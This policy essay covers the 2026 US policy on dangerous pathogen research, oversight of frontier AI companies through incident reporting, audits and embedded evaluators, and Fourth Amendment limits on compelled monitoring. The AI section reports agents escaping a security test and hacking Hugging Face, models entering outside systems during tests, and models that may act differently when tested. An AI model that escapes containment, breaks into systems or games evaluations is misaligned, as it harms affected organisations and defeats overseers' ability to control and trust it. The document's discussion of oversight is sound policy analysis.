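Earlier American policies relied mainly on lists. The 2012 policy on dual-use research covered 15 agents and toxins and seven types of experiment. The government added duties for universities in 2014 and guidance on potential pandemic pathogens in 2017, then combined and widened these rules in 2024. In *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, an update for a federation of biology societies, Cobb (2026) describes the 2026 policy as shifting the focus from a limited list of pathogens to the possible consequences of the research.

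A scientist can check a list quickly, and two universities checking the same project will usually get the same answer. But a list mostly contains known dangers. Mousepox was not among the 15 agents in the 2012 policy, and a newly discovered bat virus would not be either, whereas the new test covers both.

In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson welcomes the change. He approves of reviewing grey areas case by case, since no lists could cover everything biology will produce. He also supports giving the main responsibility to the scientist who leads the project.

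A broad reading of the rules could hinder tuberculosis research. A laboratory that exposes the bacteria to an existing drug, to learn how resistance develops, may well end up with resistant bacteria. This is the third outcome on the government's list, so whether the rules cover the experiment depends on whether it "could" have serious consequences for society. Mark Harrington, who directs the Treatment Action Group, which campaigns on tuberculosis, objected in comments on the interim rules of 2025 that not all work on a pathogen makes it stronger or more dangerous. He warned that keeping the rules' broad interpretation would end many necessary studies.

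Some supporters of tighter rules are also uneasy about the policy. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls on risky pathogen research, says in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that agencies could apply it in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive".

The U.S. Government says the policy replaces several complex and subjective policies with "a single, clear standard". That is hard to accept, because no one can look up whether a project meets part of the standard. Scientists must halt a funded project that has not been through the national review if it has "the potential to meet" the definition of *potential* dangerous research.

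A consequence-based test is still probably the better way to catch the rare experiment that no list covers. Agencies could make the test more predictable by publishing worked examples and naming routine experiments that need no further review unless something unexpected happens. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) takes a similar approach to laboratory safety, proposing to extend NIH's safety rules to all biohazards while reducing the paperwork for low-risk work.

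### Private money and foreign partners

The ban follows federal money, so the same experiment can face very different rules depending on who pays for it and where it happens.

| The project | What the policy requires |
|---|---|
| Federally funded, in the United States | No dangerous gain-of-function research; national review of potential cases |
| Privately funded, at an institution with federal life sciences money | The institution must assess it and report dangerous or potential cases every year |
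| Privately funded, at an institution without federal money | Encouragement to follow equivalent procedures |
| Federally funded, in a "country of concern" | No life sciences research of any kind |
| Federally funded, in another foreign country | No dangerous gain-of-function research; a check on local oversight if the work could pose a threat |

A university must tell the government about a risky project funded by a private foundation, even though the policy does not forbid the project. The agency should treat the report as confidential business information, which protects the foundation's secrets. But the foundation may have chosen the project partly because federal officials had no say in it.

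A company that takes no federal money has no such duty, although ignoring the government's advice could hurt its chances of getting federal money later. The government accepts that it needs new legislation to stop dangerous research everywhere, and a working group will look at privately funded work. Until then, the ban may push some experiments to places where officials know less about them.

The foreign restrictions apply to far more than research on dangerous viruses. Federal agencies may not fund even a study of crop genetics or heart disease if it takes place in a country of concern, or if a listed person or institution carries it out anywhere outside the United States. The government argues that it cannot rely on safety oversight in a country that may not cooperate. That is a good reason to keep risky virus work out of such a country, but a much weaker one for ending a joint study of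 heart disease.

Intelligence and health officials, among others, are to draw up the lists of countries, institutions and individuals, and publish them "as appropriate". This seems to allow some names to go unpublished, so a scientist could lose collaborators without knowing why. The policy also does not describe any way for a listed scientist to challenge the decision.

Other rules also burden foreign partners. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, says NIH now requires many international projects to apply through a separate structure in which each foreign project gets its own linked award. NIH also treats most foreign co-authorship as a sign that part of the project takes place abroad. American scientists now have a practical reason to choose a colleague in the United States over an equally good one abroad.

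### Paused projects and late guidance

President Trump ordered the new policy in May 2025 and gave officials 120 days to write it, but it took more than a year. He told the health department to suspend dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. Two days after the order, NIH stopped considering new grants for research that met its definition, according to the magazine Reason (2025). NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) set out steps in June for terminating or suspending existing work.

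ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, led scientific organisations in writing a letter protesting against the suspension of "dozens of grants". The organisations wrote that the projects were already under close review and that stopping them would slow the development of treatments and diagnostics. The Treatment Action Group says the suspended awards it examined had passed peer review and complied with biohazard rules.

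Both groups represent people with a stake in the research, and compliance with the old rules proves little if those rules were too narrow. But the length of the pause is hard to defend. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says flagged projects stay on hold until NIH has its own requirements in place, so scientists can't redesign their experiments to meet those requirements in the meantime.

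One section of the policy gives agencies 180 days to issue guidance, and another gives them 120. NIH adopted the shorter deadline, which fell on 17 November 2026. A week later, Harvard Medical School's page still listed the policy under future changes and showed no NIH guidance on it, although it included an NIH notice from 16 November on another subject. If NIH had published no guidance by then, projects it suspended in June 2025 had been waiting for about 17 months, nearly half the length of a three-year research contract.

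Universities prepared for the 2024 policy. COGR, an association of research institutions, worked through the policy's requirements with biosafety officers and raised concerns with the government. Reason says the Trump administration then suspended the policy before it took effect.

There is little data on the cost of complying with the new policy. As a rough illustration, a university with 1,000 life sciences projects and 3,000 researchers would need 3,500 hours a year, or about two full-time jobs, if assessing each project took half an hour and each researcher did an hour of compulsory annual training. A large university can afford this. A small college might struggle more to find five qualified committee members, and the policy is unclear about whether it needs a committee. One section requires a committee only where research could become dangerous, but another requires one at every institution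 with federal life sciences funding.

Self-censorship is even harder to measure, because a scientist who drops an idea before writing a proposal leaves no record. One critic thinks the policy is meant to have a chilling effect, but the government denies any intention to impede research or its publication. A scientist who declares a risk faces months of review, and one who misses it may lose five years of funding, so scientists have an incentive to choose safer questions. The public will be better off without some of the abandoned experiments, but nobody knows how many useful ones will be abandoned too.

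### People who never agreed to the risk

Volunteers in a vaccine trial sign a consent form, but someone who catches a virus that escaped from a laboratory never consented to the risk and may live on another continent. In 2004, a student caught SARS at a laboratory in Beijing and infected her mother, who died. A history of laboratory leaks in the medical journal BMJ, summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, found that they are "not uncommon".

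Academic freedom usually protects a scientist's right to ask unpopular questions and publish unwelcome answers. It is a much less convincing argument for a right to expose strangers to a new disease. Suppose an experiment has a one-in-100,000 chance of starting a pandemic that kills 10 million people. The expected death toll is 100, and the experiment's likely benefits should be worth at least that many lives. If the chance is really one in ten million, the expected toll is one death. Nobody can measure such small probabilities well, so reviewers who agree on the ethics may still reach opposite conclusions.

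A ban on gain-of-function research could leave the country less ready for an outbreak, and people who never agreed to the ban would also bear that risk. Allen Segal, chief strategy officer of the American Society for Microbiology (ASM), would rather invest in safer facilities and better training than prohibit the work. His proposal suits many of the leaks that have actually happened. The SARS virus that leaked in Beijing was natural, so a ban on gain-of-function research would not have saved the student's mother.

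Better laboratories protect less against misuse than against accidents, because an attacker can try to copy a published method. The case for a ban is therefore strongest when an experiment would create a new ability to cause a pandemic and a safer method could answer much the same question. It is weakest for ordinary work on diseases that already kill people, where good containment removes most of the danger.

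### Who decides, and what the public can read

The scientist who proposes an experiment usually understands it best but also has the most to gain from its approval. The university has a similar interest because it shares in the grant. The policy therefore adds outside reviewers and encourages universities to put local residents on their committees. Residents may know little virology, but they can ask what happens to the neighbourhood if something goes wrong.

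The government describes the national body as an "independent third-party" reviewer. Its members must not have conflicts of interest, but the agencies that fund the research created it and receive its recommendations, and officials can sit on it. According to Reason, biosafety advocates would prefer public oversight that is independent of the department paying for the work, which only Congress can create.

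The president's staff also have considerable influence. The Executive Office of the President has the final say on agencies' plans for applying the policy, and its budget office receives scientists' attestations on potentially dangerous and foreign projects. A White House that disliked a field of research, or the scientists in it, could use vague definitions to obstruct them. A body with fixed terms, published criteria and a duty to give reasons would be harder to misuse, and scientists could contest its mistakes more easily.

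Such safeguards depend partly on openness. Since June 2025, NIH has expected universities to post the minutes of their biosafety committees, which oversee everyday laboratory safety. Under NIH's proposed rules, universities would also have to keep a current list of committee members on their websites, use a standard template for minutes, and report any incident in the two highest-security types of laboratory, even a possible exposure (NIH, 2026). The public can already obtain incident reports through freedom of information requests.

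The committees that review potential gain-of-function research will probably be less open. Universities may have committee members sign non-disclosure agreements and must avoid releasing information that could harm security. The national body will name its members and report on its recommendations every year, but it will leave out security-sensitive details, trade secrets and sensitive personal information.

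Some secrecy is necessary, because a full explanation of why reviewers rejected an experiment could show an attacker what to try, and naming the scientist could expose her to threats. But publishing the number of proposals, the share rejected, the average delay and the general type of risk would help an attacker very little, and it would show whether the review stops a few extreme projects or holds up a whole field. Reviewers could release fuller reasons years later, once the details are no longer dangerous.

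Secrecy offers less protection once an experiment has been done. In 2011, an American advisory board asked two teams to leave key details out of papers on bird flu viruses that they had altered to spread through the air between ferrets. The board reversed its advice in 2012 after seeing revised versions, and journals published both papers. Even if the board had kept to its original advice, the teams would still have had the viruses, and other scientists would have known that the experiment could work.

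## Inspection, audit and reporting at AI companies

The US government can attach conditions to a virologist's grant, but the largest AI companies pay for their own research and keep most of the evidence about it private. Outsiders have four ways to see some of this evidence. They can read reports that companies must file by law, test a model before its release, audit a company's claims against its records, or place evaluators inside the company for weeks or months.

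### Why pressure grew in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke out of a security test at OpenAI and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had also got into outside organisations' systems during tests. Nobody at either company had told them to do this.

A victim of a break-in by an AI agent can find traces of it on its own servers, but investigators need the developer's records to learn why the agent did it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, helped document the Hugging Face incident. It wants investigators to read transcripts of what the agents did, interview staff and study the training that might have encouraged the behaviour, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

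*California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* (Hindustan Times) reports that AI companies often disclosed incidents weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. In response, the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI in August, and 15 states issued a joint demand, described in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office).

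California went furthest, serving its own subpoena in September and suing OpenAI on 16 November for creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered the state mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026). The attorney general counts at least 80 incidents and says OpenAI has not answered his detailed questions about them.

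OpenAI replies that it published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and told the affected organisations. It also says the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* notes that no court has tested the allegations. But even with a subpoena, a state will struggle to tell what a company has left out when only the company has the full list.

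### Reports that the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Its strictest rules apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. OpenAI also uses its framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets European requirements.

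Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most kinds of incident in the definition involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, but a model deceiving its developer also counts if the deception clearly increases the risk of catastrophe. A company could therefore argue that it does not have to report an agent that broke into someone's server but hurt nobody.

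New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois lawmakers have also taken up the subject in SB 315.

Officials who read these reports see only the company's own account. They don't see the transcripts, the internal arguments, or any incident that the company missed or considered too minor to report. The reports are still useful because a company can face penalties for a false one and employees can compare it with what they know.

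Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has had the power to demand technical documents, run its own evaluations and order corrections, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of global turnover, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

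The AI Office sent its first requests in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. In one, the Office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models in use. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. A request does not mean that a company has broken the law, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes.

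In October, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, disclosed that the EU AI Office had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The requests concerned the summer's incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The two companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient.

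Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to these incidents. One likely reason is that its duties mainly concern models a company puts on the European market, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental versions. Virkkunen says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. If she is wrong, European officials may have little power over models that are still experimental, as these were.

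### Testing a model before release

Outside testers can send a model thousands of questions before its release to find out, for instance, whether it helps a beginner make a pathogen. But they usually don't see its training data, the records of how staff used earlier versions, or the software meant to catch misbehaviour.

Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether models secretly work against their developers, gives three reasons why testing a finished model is not enough. Some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. The danger also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures. And a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) concludes that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour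 behind the Hugging Face attack.

Apollo would get more work from deeper access, but its argument is consistent with the timing of the attack. Tests before release are better suited to preventing misuse by customers, because customers will use much the same finished model as the testers.

In the United States, a company can refuse to let government testers examine its models, because the presidential order of June 2026 provides for voluntary access. The European Commission has more power. It can evaluate a model itself if the company's answers are insufficient, and the AI Act lets it request the source code. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on what companies tell it.

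### Auditing what a company claims

An auditor examines the evidence for a claim, such as a company's statement that its monitoring would catch a misbehaving model. In a 2025 pilot, METR reviewed a risk report by Anthropic. The company shared unredacted internal documents, answered written questions and let METR interview key employees.

METR later reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from AI that automates AI research. According to the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR's evidence included five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. An auditor with this access can keep the removed passages secret and still tell the public whether they support the company's conclusion. But the auditor may never learn about a document that the company did not hand over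 and the auditor did not know to ask for.

These audits are voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI agreed to independent evaluations in the White House accord of September 2026, but any of them can leave it. Some members of Congress have proposed a bill that would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to independent security audits. Anthropic and OpenAI have since announced programmes that they link to the accord and that go beyond an ordinary audit.

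### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that his company would also give evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic gave METR that kind of access in October. In November, OpenAI announced narrower agreements with METR, Apollo Research, the non-profit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of AI models.

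The table compares three of these arrangements, based on CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
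| What they see | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors see them | Relevant code, data, training results and intermediate versions of agreed models | A handful of models, selected safety tests and many past transcripts |
| What stays hidden | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Anything OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons | Anything OpenAI declines to add on request |
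| What they may publish | Their findings, with narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly | Their conclusions, with possible redactions of the evidence | Their report, with possible redactions and no results on internal-only models |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction, because the public has most reason to worry about experimental models it cannot examine. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on them. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's, and hopes for a broader assessment in early 2027.

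Critics accuse OpenAI of breaking Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

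Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the agreements fall short of the promise but welcomes them because OpenAI signed them voluntarily. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. METR has more freedom because it can set its own priorities, within agreed limits on access, when it looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind.

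### Who chooses and pays the inspectors

According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent examiners in the largest banks. The comparison leaves out the important difference that a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners, because their authority comes from the law.

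In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell argues that six people cannot audit a leading AI company, because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its internal reports and would inevitably leave some unread. He still prefers six evaluators to none, and suggests judging Anthropic by whether it adds evaluators as its models improve.

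Financial ties to a company can make an inspector less willing to criticise it. Anthropic directly pays the consulting firm Accenture, its first named embedded evaluator, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate.

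Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends. In August, METR said it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Outside funding makes it easier for evaluators to give an AI company bad news, but the company can still choose a different evaluator next time. A law could remove that choice by letting a public body appoint the evaluators and charge the company for them.

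### Trade secrets and leverage over companies

Safety evaluators may need details of a company's training methods that could also be valuable to its rivals. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks.

Inspection creates a risk of leaks. METR says attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. An organisation that works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI would be a tempting target, and its staff could unintentionally carry ideas from one company to the other. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) lists conflict disclosures and "cool off periods" among the company's protocols.

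Redactions can protect these secrets, but they can also hide a company's mistakes. Under its agreement with Apollo, OpenAI cannot remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain publicly how a redaction affects its conclusions. Readers still cannot check the missing evidence, so their confidence in those conclusions depends largely on how far they trust Apollo.

Government inspection raises a further concern because the state can use what its inspectors learn. A model that is good at finding software flaws would interest an intelligence agency as well as a safety tester. Officials who can keep a model off the market could also gain influence over what the model tells people. European rules require companies to address risks such as "harmful manipulation" and threats to fundamental rights. Assessing these risks leaves more room for political judgement than assessing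 whether a model can help build a virus. An official could press a company to change a model's answers about an election without issuing an order.

Voluntary access does not remove this danger, because a company that needs export licences or government contracts may find it hard to refuse a White House request and may have no formal order to challenge in court. A statute that limits testing to named dangers and forbids testers to share a model with other agencies would protect the company better than an informal promise. It would also protect users who want answers that officials have not shaped.

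### Employees who talk to outsiders

Von Arx wants evaluators to interview employees because employees can point out what an outsider has missed. But opening a company's internal messages to evaluators would intrude on employees' privacy, since those messages may include complaints about a manager or plans for medical leave as well as discussions of model safety. Evaluators could search only the channels used for relevant projects.

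OpenAI's approved lists make it harder for employees to raise concerns. If someone who is not on the list approaches an Apollo evaluator, the evaluator must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantial. An employee with a complaint about OpenAI would then have to reveal her identity to the company. Even after an approved conversation, Apollo cannot publish what it heard unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may, however, say publicly that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

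OpenAI also fired three employees who worked on safety, and they later said they feared the company was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Colleagues may now hesitate to help investigators, although the dismissals do not prove retaliation.

Employees therefore need a way to report concerns without going through their employer. California's law protects staff responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. An engineer who finds a problem outside her own job may have weaker protection. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026) reports that the AI Office has opened its own whistleblower tool.

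Company policies add to these laws. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* prohibits retaliation, offers an anonymous hotline and recognises employees' right to report to government agencies, including the California attorney general. AIWI, which reviews such policies, found it the most comprehensive public commitment from a leading AI company at the time, and noted that xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not yet published their policies.

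### Open models and universities

A developer cannot monitor a model that others run on their own hardware, so a rule requiring monitoring after release favours companies that keep their models on their own servers. This could reduce the supply of open models, which universities need in order to study a model's inner workings without a company's permission.

The EU's AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from some of the paperwork, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk, which seems reasonable, since an open licence does not make a model less dangerous. The Act also exempts models developed solely for scientific research. Few universities come near the thresholds in California's law.

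Academics may lose more from how companies grant access. If only a handful of approved organisations can examine the most advanced models, everyone else must rely on those organisations' reports. Transluce says embedded assessments cannot replace public transparency, and it supports wider access for other researchers.

### The customer's side

Supporters of inspection can fairly answer many privacy objections by pointing out that these duties apply to a few large companies and affect few private citizens. An incident report about a runaway agent describes the company's software and need not name any users. METR has unusually deep access to Anthropic but cannot see customer data.

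The answer is weaker when companies have to watch their customers. In its requests, the AI Office asks companies how they monitor the use of their models. Suppose 100 million people each have ten conversations a week with a chatbot, and software wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 100,000. The software would still flag 10,000 harmless conversations a week, and some would include questions about illness or politics that the user would not want an employee to read.

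Identity checks for restricted functions affect far fewer people. In February 2026, OpenAI introduced a programme that gives people who do cybersecurity work fuller access to its models if they verify their identity. A hospital's security engineer might show identification and accept closer monitoring so that a model will search the hospital's software for flaws. A biologist who wants answers that the usual filters block might have to describe an unpublished project, much as she would to a DNA supplier.

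This is a fair exchange if the function could help someone attack a power grid or make a pathogen, and if everyone else can use the ordinary product without proving who they are. It is harder on independent researchers because, like community biologists ordering DNA, they have no institution to vouch for them. They need another route to approval and a way to appeal.

Routine monitoring needs tighter limits because most people it covers never asked for a restricted function. As with flagged DNA orders, a person should review a flagged conversation before the company reports it to the police, and companies could delete the conversations that a reviewer clears.

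## Legal limits on compelled monitoring

US constitutional law places few limits on an AI company that chooses to read a flagged conversation and then calls the police. The Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches applies to the government, not private firms, but it can also cover a search that the government requires a company to carry out. Many monitoring schemes depend on private companies to do the searching.

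In *Compute Monitoring*, an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, Lisa Lu (2025) concludes that the government can probably demand objective figures from cloud providers, such as how many chips a customer used and for how long. She expects demands for the customer's encrypted data to raise constitutional problems. These are predictions, because the 2024 draft cloud rule she analyses never took effect.

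### When a company searches for the government

Lu first asks who is conducting the search. If a company searches its customers' files for its own reasons, officials may use what it finds. If it searches mainly to help the government, courts treat it as a government agent, and the Fourth Amendment applies.

The federal appeals courts, which each cover a region or "circuit", use different tests to decide whether a company's search counts as a government search. Three circuits ask whether the government knew of the search and went along with it, and whether the company meant to help the government or serve its own ends. Two others ask whether the company performed a public function, whether the government compelled the search, and whether the two cooperated.

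Many of the cases concern images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires online platforms to report such images when they find them, but it doesn't require them to look. Google chooses to search, using software that compares a digital fingerprint of each file with those of known images. In 2020 the Sixth Circuit held that searching did not make Google a government agent, because Congress had compelled only the report. In a case about Facebook, the Seventh Circuit accepted the company's bare statement that it had "an independent business purpose" for its monitoring.

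The draft cloud rule would have required providers to report foreign customers' training runs that they knew about, but not to scan anything. Lu therefore thinks it would not have turned them into government agents. A duty to inspect training data probably would have that effect. The big cloud companies give no public sign of inspecting this data today, and they have built services that keep their own staff out of customers' data, so they would struggle to show a business reason for starting. The proposal that providers work out whether a large customer is training a model falls in between, because it would require them to look, but only at traffic they can already see.

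A second rule, the private-search doctrine, limits what officials may do with a report. Without a warrant, they may repeat the company's search but not go beyond it. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit held that the government exceeded Google's search when it viewed files that Google's software had flagged but no employee had opened. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits have allowed similar searches, partly because they considered the software's match so reliable that opening the file only confirmed it.

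An automatic flag that nobody has checked is therefore risky to use as evidence in some parts of the country. Human review reduces that risk, but the more a provider reviews because the law requires it, the harder it is to call the review private.

### What customers can expect to keep private

A government search breaches the Fourth Amendment only if it intrudes on a reasonable expectation of privacy, meaning that the person actually expects privacy and society accepts that expectation as reasonable. The main obstacle for customers is the third-party doctrine, under which people lose this protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to bank records in 1976 and to dialled telephone numbers in 1979.

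The Court has since narrowed the doctrine for mobile phones. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), investigators obtained 127 days of a suspect's phone location records with a court order but no warrant. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* explains that the Court held that the records were protected even though the phone companies had them.

The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) extended this to much smaller amounts of data. Police investigating a bank robbery in Virginia made Google identify phones within 150 metres of the building around the time of the crime. Google first gave them anonymous data on 19 users, then more data on nine, and finally three names. The Court held that this was a search, however short the period, because location records reveal so much and users do not "share" them with Google in the ordinary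 sense. It left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

Lu wrote before *Chatrie*, but her distinction between content and business records still holds. She expects courts to treat chips purchased and usage logs like dialled numbers, which a phone company records to run its business. Training data and unfinished models are content. *Chatrie* supports her on this point, since the Court remarked that people reasonably see emails and documents as their own even when Google stores them. The case offers weaker support for keeping a customer's bill for 10,000 chips private, because the bill reveals a business plan but not anyone's home or place of worship.

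Some courts still read the third-party doctrine broadly. Fallon, a lawyer who writes about data privacy, cites a pre-*Chatrie* ruling by the Pennsylvania Supreme Court that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches.

Encryption arguably strengthens the customer's case, because someone who encrypts a file plainly wants it kept private. Lu compares an encrypted file to a locked briefcase, and a few lower courts have drawn similar comparisons. The law professor Orin Kerr has argued since 2001 that the comparison is wrong, because the Fourth Amendment regulates the government's access to things and not its understanding of them. He reasons that police may piece together a shredded letter or translate a foreign-language one if they hold it lawfully, and that they likewise need no warrant to decrypt a file they already lawfully have.

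In *Double Clicking on Fourth Amendment Protection*, Lu defends the lock-and-key comparison against Kerr and argues that his main cases don't fit modern encryption. Lu adds that nobody can guess a good encryption key the way a translator can learn a language.

Kerr's argument would matter less in the cloud than it first appears to. He accepts that the Fourth Amendment may regulate how officials obtain an encrypted file, and compelling a cloud provider to report is one way to obtain it. According to the Cato Institute, he has also argued that courts should require a warrant for the contents of protected internet communications. So even if Kerr is right about decryption, a regulator could not simply order providers to hand over everyone's encrypted training data and then try to decrypt it.

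### What a click on "I agree" is worth

A company could try to avoid these questions by getting its customers to consent. One federal court held that a Microsoft customer had agreed to a search of his cloud folders, because the terms of service let Microsoft open and disclose them to enforce its rules. But the Sixth Circuit held that an email provider's right to enter an account did not eliminate the customer's expectation of privacy. A New York court found consent where the terms made clear that the company would actively help the police, but not where they mentioned such help only in passing.

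Amazon, Microsoft and Google leave cloud customers in control of their data, and none of them tells customers in its terms that it will search that data for law enforcement. Lu doubts that accepting such terms amounts to consent to a search. A new law could make every provider add a clause that explicitly permits searches, but a start-up that needs 10,000 chips could not then find a provider without one, so its agreement would be hard to call voluntary.

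### A DNA supplier that must screen every order

The difference between reporting and searching matters for synthetic DNA. Under NSTM-6, certified suppliers must have orders screened, and flagged orders go to federal authorities, so the duty is to search as well as to report. The rest of this argument is inferred from cases on other subjects, and no court has tested it on DNA screening.

Suppliers would argue that they screen orders voluntarily. The policy binds federally funded researchers, and a supplier need not seek their business. Many suppliers also screened orders for years before any rule required it, which suggests that they, like Facebook, have an independent purpose for doing so.

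*Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989) weakens this defence. Federal rules allowed railways to test staff for drugs after certain safety violations but did not require it. The Supreme Court still applied the Fourth Amendment, because the government had strongly encouraged the tests and wanted access to the results. A supplier that began screening only to get its certificate would find it hard to call its screening private. S. 3741, a Senate bill, would have the Commerce Department require screening, which would leave the supplier no choice.

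The customer would still need a reasonable expectation of privacy, and most claims would probably fail on that requirement. A virologist sends her sequence to the supplier so that the supplier can make the molecule. This looks more like handing a cheque to a bank than carrying a phone that records its own location.

Someone who prints DNA on a benchtop synthesiser has a better argument against compelled monitoring. A judge could see the rule that a verified screener must approve most jobs as government intrusion into the laboratory, particularly if the user has to send the sequence off-site in readable form.

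If screening is a search, it could still be reasonable. The Court upheld the railway tests without warrants because they served a "special need" beyond ordinary policing, which was safety. Preventing a pandemic surely counts as such a need. But in *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), the Court rejected the same defence for a public hospital that tested pregnant patients for cocaine and passed positive results to the police. A screening scheme that mainly stops dangerous orders resembles the railway tests, but it begins to resemble the hospital's testing if it sends every raw match to the FBI. This legal risk is another reason for a person to review a flag before anyone reports it.

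A separate question is what legal authority officials would need to obtain the stored records. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2026) discusses the law professor Paul Ohm's work on "reverse searches", in which police start with a fact and ask a company for everyone who matches it. Examples include the request in *Chatrie* and, hypothetically, a demand that suppliers name everyone who bought part of a particular virus in the past eight years. If the third-party doctrine covers DNA orders, officials might need only a subpoena for this, which is much easier to get than a warrant. Congress could require a warrant even if the courts decide that the Constitution does not.

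### Reports that need judgement and software that decrypts

The companies that do the monitoring also have rights. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. Courts usually allow compelled commercial statements if they are purely factual, uncontroversial and not too burdensome, a test from a 1985 Supreme Court case about lawyers' advertising.

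Lu thinks a requirement to report that a customer ran a training job, with its date and amount of compute, would easily hold up in court. The provider already keeps such figures to run its business, and courts would accept national security as a good reason for asking. The draft rule also required someone to judge whether a model could help with malicious cyber activity. Lu argues that courts might not treat such a judgement as purely factual, and might then demand a much stronger justification.

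DNA suppliers face a milder version of this problem. They can report a match to a listed virus as a fact, but an "unresolved concern" about a customer's purpose is an opinion. American banks, however, have long had to report transactions they find suspicious, which also requires judgement. If courts accepted Lu's argument against every reporting requirement that involves judgement, a large part of financial regulation would be at risk, and they seem unlikely to go that far.

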